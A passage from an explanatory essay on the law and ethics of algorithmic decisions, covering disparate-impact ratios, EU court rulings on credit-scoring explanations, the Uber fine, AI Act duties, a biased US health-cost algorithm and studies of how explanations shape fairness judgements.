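| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 120 | 42 | 35% |

The women's rate divided by the men's is 35/50, or 0.70. Guidelines that United States agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination. The software would have had to recommend 48 women, six more than it did, to reach 0.80.

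The software can produce such a gap without using gender as an input, since a proxy such as part-time work can have the same effect. A recruiter who handles a few applications a day is unlikely to notice it. Even the employer needs enough cases before the ratio is reliable. For example, if the software recommended five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be 0.60, but recommending one more woman would raise it to 0.80.

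A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Under United States employment law, the employer can defend the selection method as related to the job and necessary for the business. Under European law, the method must serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes, but the prohibition in employment law remains, and applicants can still sue.

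Someone also has to decide which result counts as favourable. In the AMS figures for people with a complete employment record, 21 per cent of women's cases and 39 per cent of men's fell in the range for group A, a ratio of 0.54. That would look like strong evidence against the system if being placed in group A were the favourable result. But people in group A were to receive less support than people in group B, so a lawyer would have to establish what each group actually got before either side could use the ratio.

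### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an organisation must explain to the affected person. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had reached its result. The agency went to court. It had told CK her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it argued that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already done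 enough, although the agency had told her nothing more.

There was also a sign that the explanation was false. The score the agency disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, but the phone company had received an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

When CK challenged the city's refusal, the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's minimum consisted of:

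- the personal data that had gone into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The agency was also to supply a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. She could then have checked whether the agency really used that formula.

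#### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether European law required all this. The Court held that an affected person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain even a complex process, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

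The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which can be useful, as it was in the Finnish case. But a decision usually has several true counterfactual explanations, as Maria's did, and the company chooses which to give. An agency could tell CK that a longer stay at her address would have helped, without mentioning that being a man would have helped too.

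The words "actually applied" matter most because the legal question is often what the company did with a person's data. An unfaithful explanation is worthless for answering that, however reasonable it sounds. The Court accordingly held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the actual assessment, and why this differed from the "equal weighting" result. Fok and Weld argued that, for a single decision, a faithful explanation is no better than an unfaithful one that lets the user check the answer. That may be true when a doctor wants the right diagnosis, but not when the question is what a company did with someone's data.

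#### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a country may not decide the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted.

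This seems a reasonable compromise, because somebody outside the company can at least test the explanation against the formula. But CK may have to trust a check she can't repeat. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK won the ruling she was trying to enforce.

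### When a score counts as the decision

CK's right to an explanation depended on the decision being automated. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can at least give her own view, contest the decision, and demand that a human step in.

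In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, which concerned Germany's best-known credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court rejected the argument that a credit agency makes no decision because it only supplies the score. If only the bank's decision counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of her score, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

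Under the judgment, the way users work with a score becomes legal evidence. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with a low score. This suggests that the officers simply follow the score, though they may have read every file and agreed with it. Records of how long they spent on each application, what else they opened, and what they did when the file contradicted the score would help to show which happened. The Austrian court that ruled for the AMS in 2025 relied on caseworkers' authority to override the software, but the AMS had abandoned the system before regular use could show how often they would override it.

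#### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for decisions that it concluded were made without any human intervention. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority, which worked on the case, Uber's software had shut drivers out of their accounts when it flagged them for suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly. The effect on drivers was significant because they cannot earn money on the platform without an account. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that the Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, and that Uber has since changed its practices.

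Uber has appealed, disputing both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated the decision to remove a driver permanently. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. The authority maintains that software did make some of the decisions to remove drivers permanently. The events date from 2018 to 2022, so the outcome may depend on what Uber can still prove about who looked at a driver's case and when.

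### What users and affected people are owed

The GDPR's right to an explanation belongs to the affected person. A caseworker can't use it to find out how her own software works, although she may have to deliver the explanation. The EU's AI Act is more relevant to users. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems and on "deployers", the organisations that use them.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they are owed |
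|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, and through it the user | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The user who oversees the system | A design that allows her to understand its limits, notice her own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Users and affected people | For users who oversee the system, training, competence and authority; for affected people, notice that the deployer uses it in decisions about them |
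| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The affected person | Access to her data; for solely automated decisions, an explanation and safeguards |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but most of the AI Act provisions in the table do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 will therefore cover an employment office's system before they cover the hospital's chest-scan program.

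Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, so lawyers could argue about whether it was postponed too. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those were postponed, so an affected person would be unwise to count on it before December 2027. It will then fill a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. Under the GDPR alone, a job-seeker might get no explanation of the score if a caseworker had properly considered it.

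Even then, a user's position will be weaker than the table suggests. Articles 13 and 14 put duties on the provider, and Article 26 puts them on the user's employer. None of these articles clearly gives a caseworker the right to demand the error rates for older clients if her office hasn't passed them on. The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme as simple as Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act.

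### The Dutch draft on explanation

The Dutch authority has also tried to set out what a good explanation contains. It published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, its notice for a May workshop, it announced that the guidance would come out later that year.

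According to PPC Land, the draft would require an organisation to give everyone a general explanation, normally before the decision, and a personal one to anybody who asks. The organisation would normally have a month to reply to a request. The personal explanation would have to include the data that counted as factors, essential elements of the algorithm such as the weights and intermediate steps, and the connection between the data and the result. That is closer to the expert's list in CK's case than to the Court's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough.

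Under the draft, which follows an Amsterdam court on this point, explanations should also avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", because they leave people unsure whether a factor counted. In its example of a refused loan, the letter should name the loan amount as the most important reason rather than tell the applicant she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". Staff must be able to give the explanation clearly, and few could do so unless someone had first explained the system to them.

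The authority thinks no technique yet explains the decisions of the most opaque models well enough. It also doesn't accept the explanations a language model generates for its own decisions. Before using a model, an organisation would have to establish whether it can explain the model's decisions at all. This resembles Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions, but the draft as PPC Land describes it makes no exception for black boxes that are far more accurate. If the final version keeps this requirement, some organisations will choose simpler models, and others will add a human reviewer so that the decision no longer counts as automated.

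### Rules elsewhere

In California, a business's legal duties depend partly on whether the person using an algorithm understands its output. From 1 January 2027, the state's regulations on automated decision-making technology require businesses to give notice and, on request, an explanation when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business can avoid these duties by involving a person, but only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who confirms scores she can't interpret would not meet the first condition.

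Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has banned them from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. A recruiter can check compliance with the postcode rule herself if she can see the algorithm's inputs.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially and directly contribute to, and the kinds of personal information the programs use. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this requirement covers decision support. But it gives people only a general description and doesn't explain how their own case was decided. Judging by the review that found little about automation on Australian agencies' websites, even a general description will be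 new for many agencies.

Since 2021, works councils in Spain have had a right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or people's chances of getting and keeping a job. This right protects workers as people affected by algorithms, so a caseworker could learn through her works council how software allocates her shifts but not how it rates her clients. It would still be a good model for informing users, since a council can hire an expert and keep what it has learned when employees leave.

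### Doubts about explanation and oversight as legal remedies

Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They thought the GDPR's version of this right was uncertain and narrow, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals information they lack the time and expertise to use. They saw more promise in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it, and in certification by outsiders.

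The Court of Justice has since removed much of the uncertainty, but CK's case supports the rest of the argument. She needed a regulator, several courts and an expert to pursue an explanation of why she was refused a 10-euro contract, and few people would persist for that long.

The Uber case partly answers this objection. The association PersonalData.IO helped drivers in France to request their data, and 171 of them complained. Their requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation, so people who use their individual rights can supply evidence for action that none of them could take alone. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC likewise asks the EU to link explanations to enforcement and redress. Users are also in a better position than the people Edwards and Veale had in mind. CK faced one decision, whereas a caseworker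 who takes a day to understand her software can use what she learns on every file.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that a description of a model is enough for a legal judgement, even if the reader understands it perfectly. For example, United States credit law requires lenders to state the main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a lender names the applicant's short time at her current address. She knows what counted against her, but not why the lender thinks time at an address predicts repayment, or whether another measure would predict it as well and exclude fewer young people. A court needs those facts to decide whether an unequal outcome is justified. They come from records of how the lender developed the model.

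The objection is weaker when a statute directly settles whether the use is legal. The Australian government's averaging put income in the wrong fortnights, and people could see this without knowing why the government chose that method. The objection is strongest for learned models that affect groups unequally. For those models, an explanation on the user's screen can only show her that the legality is in question.

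In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He thinks the policies may even make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who supposedly checks it, and the employee takes the blame if the algorithm causes harm. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

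Much of the experimental evidence supports Green, since people often accepted wrong advice even when it came with reasons. The best counterexample is the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who followed faulty scores less often than correct ones. Robodebt is also a reason to keep people in the process, because the scheme sent out debts that an official could have recognised as wrong from a few payslips. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with all of this. An agency could plant known errors among real cases and count how many its staff catch, and a court could then treat the result as evidence of whether the staff's involvement was real.

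### Which questions a user can settle

A frontline user can settle some legal questions herself, can supply evidence on others, and should leave several alone:

| Question | What the user can do | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data about this person correct? | Settle it with the person and the file | A court, if they still disagree |
| Does the calculation follow a clear statutory rule? | Settle it, if she has both texts | A lawyer or court, if the wording is open to dispute |
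| Does the system use a forbidden input? | Notice a suspicious one on the list | A lawyer, who knows the exceptions; an auditor, for proxies |
| Do outcomes differ unlawfully between groups? | Very little from single files | An auditor counts; a court judges the justification |
| Does a person really decide? | Report how much time, information and authority she has | A regulator or court, using records of many decisions |
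| Can the affected person contest the decision? | Check that the notice arrived and explain how to object | A court, if the organisation refuses a review |
| Is there a legal basis for the system? | Ask to see it | A lawyer, regulator or court |

A caseworker can find it hard to tell a clear rule from a disputed one. In June 2026 the High Court of Australia had to interpret the same fortnightly rule again, in the case of Matthew Chaplin, a student who worked at a grocery shop. His employer paid him weekly, and his pay weeks did not line up with his benefit fortnights. Officials could see from his payslips when he had received the money, but not always in which fortnight he had earned it. Five judges held that in such cases the income counts in the fortnight he received it. Nobody could have expected a caseworker to work that out, but she could have known that spreading a year's income over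 26 fortnights was wrong.

A caseworker who finds a conflict between the software and the statute also needs someone to report it to. Hunt's *Australian court case reveals flaws in 'robo-debt' benefits programme* reports a union leader's statement that frontline Centrelink staff had warned their managers of "serious problems" before the scheme began. The union had an interest in saying so, and the statement doesn't specify whether the staff meant legal problems. On her own, a caseworker can only correct the file in front of her. To get the rule changed for everyone, she needs a manager or legal department that has to answer her in writing, and a regulator she can approach if they don't.

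## Judging whether the use is ethical

A caseworker can check whether a formula is legal by comparing it with a statute, but there is no similar text that settles whether a system is ethical to use. She also needs to know what her organisation wants the system to achieve, which outcomes count as success in its target, and who is harmed when it is wrong. She can't learn this from the calculation alone, because one office can use a score to find people who need the best courses while another uses the same score to turn people away.

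Hayes and colleagues use the term "moral transparency" for information that lets people tell which values and goals a system supports and which it conflicts with. They point out that complete openness about the algorithm is not always necessary or sufficient for this. An algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care is a good example, because the harm came from the outcome it was designed to predict.

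### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. According to industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and those patients' medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

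The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

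The problem was the algorithm's target; race was not an input. The developers needed a measure of "health needs" that was available in insurance data, and they chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted those costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, the costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average.

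Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. Poorer patients, even if insured, may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will underrate the needs of people who get less care than they need. A careful office would have checked calibration separately for Black and White patients but found little wrong, because that check compares predicted costs with actual costs.

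### What a patient's doctor would have seen

Explanations of single scores would not have revealed the problem. Take two invented patients, Carl and Ruth, who have the same four chronic illnesses. Carl sees three specialists and had an operation last year, so his care cost 14,000 dollars. Ruth loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor and goes only when she has to, so hers cost 6,000. Carl gets a place automatically, while Ruth's score sends her file to her doctor. If the software came with explanations, the doctor might read these:

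| Kind of explanation | What Ruth's doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Low spending and few specialist visits last year lowered her score |
| Counterfactual explanation | With one more hospital stay last year, she would have qualified |
| Similar past cases | Patients with records like hers cost about 6,500 dollars the following year |

All three explanations could be faithful to the model. The doctor could still easily conclude that Ruth is coping well, since healthy people do spend less on care. Race doesn't appear in any of them because the algorithm doesn't use it. The similar cases come closest to revealing the problem, because an alert doctor might wonder why a programme for sick people measures spending.

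The real doctors had no such explanations, but they did have information from the patients' health records and insurance claims. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not entirely free to choose, but there is little sign that looking at individual files corrected the algorithm's bias.

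One line in a model card, "Target: total medical costs in the coming year", would have helped Ruth's doctor more than any of the three explanations, provided the doctor also knew that equally ill patients don't cost the same. The manufacturer seems not to have noticed this. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A doctor who knew the target could have suspected a problem, but confirming it took the health records of thousands of people.

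### The same score for another purpose

An insurer could use the same cost predictions to set next year's budget without treating Ruth unfairly, because she will probably cost less than Carl. The predictions become unfair when a hospital uses them to decide who needs help.

Predicting cost was not an absurd choice even for the care programme, which was partly meant to save money. A developer who supplied a cost prediction to a cost-conscious client would have kept Mason's covenant with values, though at Ruth's expense. To see how much depended on that choice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

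| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three perform reasonably well by the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. In the company's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The combined target reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with race still excluded from the inputs.

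### Being fair and being able to tell

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, separate two things that people may want when they ask for a fair system. The "substantial" side of the demand is that the system be fair, and the "epistemic" side is that people be able to assess whether it is.

Explanations can help people assess any property of a system, but they don't necessarily change the property. If the hospital had told its doctors about the cost target in 2013, they could have assessed the algorithm better, but it would have ranked the same patients in the same order. Patients like Ruth would have benefited only once somebody acted on the information. With other aims, assessing a property and changing it are more closely linked. For example, a user who understands an output can decide more independently, so an explanation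 that lets her assess her autonomy also increases it.

An explanation might convince people that a system is fair when it isn't, or make them suspicious of one that is. To find out whether an explanation helps people assess fairness, researchers need to compare systems that differ in fairness and check whether people rate the fairer ones as fairer. In 2021 there was little evidence of any kind on explanations and fairness. Of the 34 publications Langer and colleagues listed as linking the two, 31 offered no empirical test.

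### Thirty people and the AMS algorithm

Schmude and colleagues examined whether people could discuss the fairness of the AMS algorithm after it was explained to them. They deliberately left open whether it was fair. They interviewed 30 people, three of them online and the rest recruited in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office. Five worked for the employment service or similar institutions, and another five were looking for work.

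Everyone received the same information, based on a flow chart that followed Hannah, a fictional job-seeker, until an employee confirmed her place in the medium group. Ten people read written comments on the chart at their own pace and could ask questions at the end. Ten heard the researcher explain it and could interrupt with questions. Ten used a web version with buttons that displayed the text, and could ask questions at the end.

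Participants next considered three job-seekers. For each, they suggested support and estimated the person's chances. They then learned what the algorithm and the employee had decided and said whether each decision was fair. Afterwards they explained how the algorithm would treat another job-seeker, a woman with care obligations, and why it gave a better rating to a similar man without such obligations. They could not look back at the explanation during these tasks.

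#### Six facets of understanding

To analyse the interviews, Schmude and colleagues used a framework from education by Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, who hold that people show understanding through six abilities, or "facets". The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| Facet | What the person can do | Example with the AMS algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the subject in their own words and make connections | Say how a score leads to a group |
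| Interpret | Make it personal through stories or comparisons | Compare a client with an unemployed relative |
| Apply | Use the knowledge in a new situation | Work out the likely group for a new client |
| Take perspective | Step back and see the wider picture | Ask whether old data fit today's labour market |
| Empathise | Respond sensitively to other people's situations and values | Imagine how a low rating feels |
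| Self-reflect | Notice how their own circumstances shape their view | Admit that a good score makes it easy to approve |

No participant showed all six facets, though several combined up to four in a single answer. People who were looking for work tended to empathise, and one of them objected that the score ignored why somebody had lost a job. People who had never dealt with the employment service more often took perspective, for example by calling the score a useful recommendation that nobody should rely on alone.

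Self-reflection often began when the researchers asked participants whether the AMS should use the algorithm on everyone, and then whether it should use it on them personally. Some opposed using it on everyone but would have accepted it for themselves, and started to examine why. One participant, a researcher with no care obligations, said the algorithm would not disadvantage her, but that she would not want it if she were less privileged.

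#### Trouble with text

Wiggins and McTighe also describe barriers to understanding, including forgetting, not being able to use what one has learned, and not realizing that one hasn't understood. People who read the explanation as text had more of these problems, and more serious ones, than people in the other groups. A car mechanic said he found it easier when someone explained things, because he could "ask until I get it". Of the 20 people who had the conversation or the web version, only one would have preferred text.

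People in the conversation group talked more and showed more interpretation, empathy and self-reflection. They asked most of their factual questions only to confirm what was already on the chart. But they also asked why the AMS wanted the algorithm, how it had chosen the standard group for comparison, and whether women automatically got fewer points. Few people would think to ask a web page such questions, which go beyond the calculation to the purpose and values behind it.

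#### From understanding to fairness judgements

All 30 participants could comment on whether the algorithm was fair, but some gave better reasons than others. The mechanic who had struggled with the text called one rating fair "because I was of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had heard the explanation in conversation, thought both the algorithm and the employee had treated a job-seeker unfairly. He considered the state of the labour market and wondered whether the employee was new to the job.

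Two participants accepted a low rating for a 49-year-old man, but for different reasons. A job-seeker compared the man with himself and noted that the man was almost old enough for the extra support that people over 50 receive. A doctoral student would perhaps have rated the man higher but was glad to see him in the low group, group C, because he needed help. If Allhutter and colleagues are right that people in group C would have got less support, the man's need for help was a reason to object to the rating.

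A few participants refused to call the algorithm fair or unfair. Some thought an objective calculation could be neither, which is a mistake, because people choose what it calculates. Several of the participants who refused understood the algorithm well in other ways. Schmude and colleagues conclude that people may need an explanation of what fairness means for an algorithm as well as of the algorithm itself.

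#### What thirty interviews can show

A study like this can show how people reason, which mistakes they make and which questions they ask. It is convincing evidence that many people without technical training can give reasons for and against a system like the AMS algorithm after a short explanation. It can't show how common any pattern is, and 22 of the 30 participants had a university degree.

The comparison between text and conversation is also weak. The conversation group averaged about 50 years old and the text group about 33, and most of the job-seekers listed in the study were in the conversation group. More talk also gives researchers more material in which to find facets. The researchers assessed understanding and fairness judgements from the same interviews. Somebody who speaks fluently will probably score well on both, so some of the link between them may come from the method. Finally,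 the study can't show whether people's judgements were sound, since it had no standard of fairness to compare them with.

### Which explanations seem fair

Larger experiments have tested how the form of an explanation affects people's sense of fairness. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three studies in which people read explanations of decisions such as loan approvals and insurance quotes. The styles of explanation included listing how much each factor counted and describing a similar past case. Participants objected to decisions that seemed arbitrary, that judged a person by what other people had done, or that failed to treat them with dignity. The style of explanation affected their sense of fairness mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation.

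That result matters for organisations that test explanations before using them. A bank that shows its test group four versions of an explanation side by side may find a clear favourite. But a real applicant will see only one version, and her view of the decision will probably depend more on what the decision was than on which explanation she saw.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of predictions about reoffending. Participants judged some styles of explanation less fair than others, even when they described the same model. The best style for exposing a fault depended on whether the fault affected the whole model or only particular cases. Participants' existing opinions about algorithms also influenced their reactions. An organisation could therefore make an unfair model look fairer by changing only the style of its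 explanations, so users' fairness ratings are poor evidence that a model is fair.

Affected people also care about what they can do after a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged a loan approval process. Explanations improved their view of how well the lender informed applicants, while a way to contest the decision improved their view of the process. The researchers found no evidence that adding human oversight made the process seem fairer, so organisations may be wrong to assume that having a caseworker sign off on decisions will reassure people.

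### When sensitive inputs are visible

The user's sense of fairness matters because it may change which recommendations she overrules. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from an AI. The AI's explanations highlighted words that had influenced its recommendation. These words were connected with the job in some explanations and with gender in others.

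In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, University of Texas writer Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those made when people saw job-related words. The explanations affected whether people trusted a recommendation but didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

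Overrides that don't improve accuracy may still make the results fairer. Suppose an AI tends to label women as teachers and men as professors. A recruiter who sees that it relied on the word "she" overrules ten "teacher" labels, of which five were correct. She has corrected five errors and introduced five others, but fewer women professors now have the wrong label. Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlighting gendered words led people to overrule recommendations that matched stereotypes, while highlighting job-related words led them to accept stereotyped errors.

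The second effect is more worrying because models often rely on proxies that look relevant. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use a protected attribute directly with models that use a proxy for it. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one, and in both cases tended to make them agree with the biased model's predictions. Telling people that a model using a proxy was biased, and that the proxy was correlated with the protected attribute, helped them recognise the unfairness more often and make fairer decisions.

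For a caseworker using the AMS algorithm, this would mean adding a sentence to the explanation. Next to the deduction for a client's district, the explanation could include how many people in such districts belong to ethnic minorities. The caseworker could not work this out from the weights.

#### Telling people how biased the AI is

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information about bias more directly. In an online experiment, 48 people without legal expertise each made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a graphic that indicated how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

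The researchers built their cases from the COMPAS data, which reflect existing differences between groups. They took a real criminal history and used it in four profiles, of a White woman, a White man, a Black woman and a Black man, with new names and ages. If participants treated these profiles differently, the difference could not come from the criminal records. The researchers also balanced the AI's recommendations so that they did not favour any group.

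Participants' decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity with the graphic than when they worked alone. But they were only marginally fairer than with the same kind of recommendations and no graphic, so the balanced recommendations may explain much of the improvement. The graphics also didn't describe a real model. The researchers generated the bias figures at random and showed each participant equal numbers of high and low ones. The graphic may have reminded participants to watch for prejudice, including their own. That would be useful, but it isn't evidence that people can use accurate information about a model's bias to correct the model's errors.

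It also matters who can use an explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes a standard called epistemic fairness, which requires an explanation to give everyone who receives it an equal chance to understand, contest and respond to a decision. Giving everyone the same explanation can fail this standard. If Schmude and colleagues' mechanic and a doctoral student received the same letter about a low rating, the student would probably be better able to challenge the rating.

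### Why people who understand a system still disagree

An obvious objection to all this is that transparency can't produce an ethical verdict, because two users can have the same accurate mental model and still disagree. Even people who agree that a system should be fair may mean different things by it. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients from group X and 100 from group Y, and its software selects patients for a care programme:

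| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the programme | 40 | 20 |
| Selected among those who need it | 30 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Selected among those who don't | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Selected among all patients | 36% | 23% |
| Selected patients who really need it | 83% | 65% |

One doctor calls this fair because patients who need the programme have the same chance of getting it in both groups, a standard researchers call equality of opportunity. The software also meets the stricter standard of equality of odds, since patients who don't need the programme also have the same chance of getting it in both groups. Another doctor calls it unfair because a larger share of group X gets in, which violates demographic parity. A third points to the last row and says that selected patients from group Y are less likely to need the programme than those from group X.

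While the groups' needs differ, no adjustment would satisfy all three doctors. The second would object even if the software made no mistakes. To select 36 per cent of group Y, the hospital would have to select 13 more patients. Only five of the group's unselected patients need the programme, so at least eight of those places would go to people who don't need it.

People without technical training also disagree about what is fair when they have a way to express their views. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people used a prototype tool to assess a credit rating system. They chose which groups to protect, how to measure fairness for each group, and how much unfairness they would accept. Most set strict limits, but the limits varied, partly because of personal preferences.

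The best reply to the objection is that transparency makes a disagreement more specific. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, a manager and a doctor might have argued about whether an algorithm should ever choose patients. Once they know what the algorithm predicts and how the alternatives performed, they can argue about whether it should predict costs or chronic conditions. They also know that if it predicted chronic conditions, the top group would account for more of the illness but less of the cost. The manager may still prefer predicting costs, but she has to defend that choice to people who know which patients would lose their places because of it.

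An ethical disagreement may also be partly about facts. Two caseworkers might argue about whether it is wrong for the AMS to deduct points for care obligations. One thinks the deduction punishes mothers, while the other thinks it moves them from group A to group B, where they get more help. The AMS could settle part of their dispute by publishing what each group receives and how many women the deduction moves into group C. They might still disagree about whether an authority should ever treat women and men differently, which no further information about the software will settle.

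This reply has limits, because people who share a vague wish for fairness may disagree more once they see the details, and an organisation can publish a target without letting anyone challenge it. There is also no good reason to leave the remaining questions of value to users alone. For example, a doctor knows more than Ruth about chronic illness, but not about how missing a day's work would affect her.

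Affected people can contribute to these decisions, though some need help to begin. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a questionnaire about AI fairness, but some found it hard to say what fairness meant to them. Twelve of the 18 participants valued fairness in how a decision is made, which most fairness assessment tools neglect because they measure only results. An employment office that consulted job-seekers only about error rates and group averages would therefore miss much of what they care about, such as whether the software should take their children into account.

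## Explanations that persuade, and language models that explain themselves

An organisation may explain a system to its staff to raise their trust in it, or to make their trust match how good the system is. These aims coincide only if the system deserves more trust than it gets. Suppose an employment office uses one program that is right about 90 per cent of clients and another that is right about 60 per cent, and caseworkers follow each program 75 per cent of the time. Explanations that got them to follow each one 90 per cent of the time would please a manager who wants staff to use the software. Clients would probably benefit in the case of the better program, but they would lose in the case of the weaker one if caseworkers on their own are right more than 60 per cent of the time.

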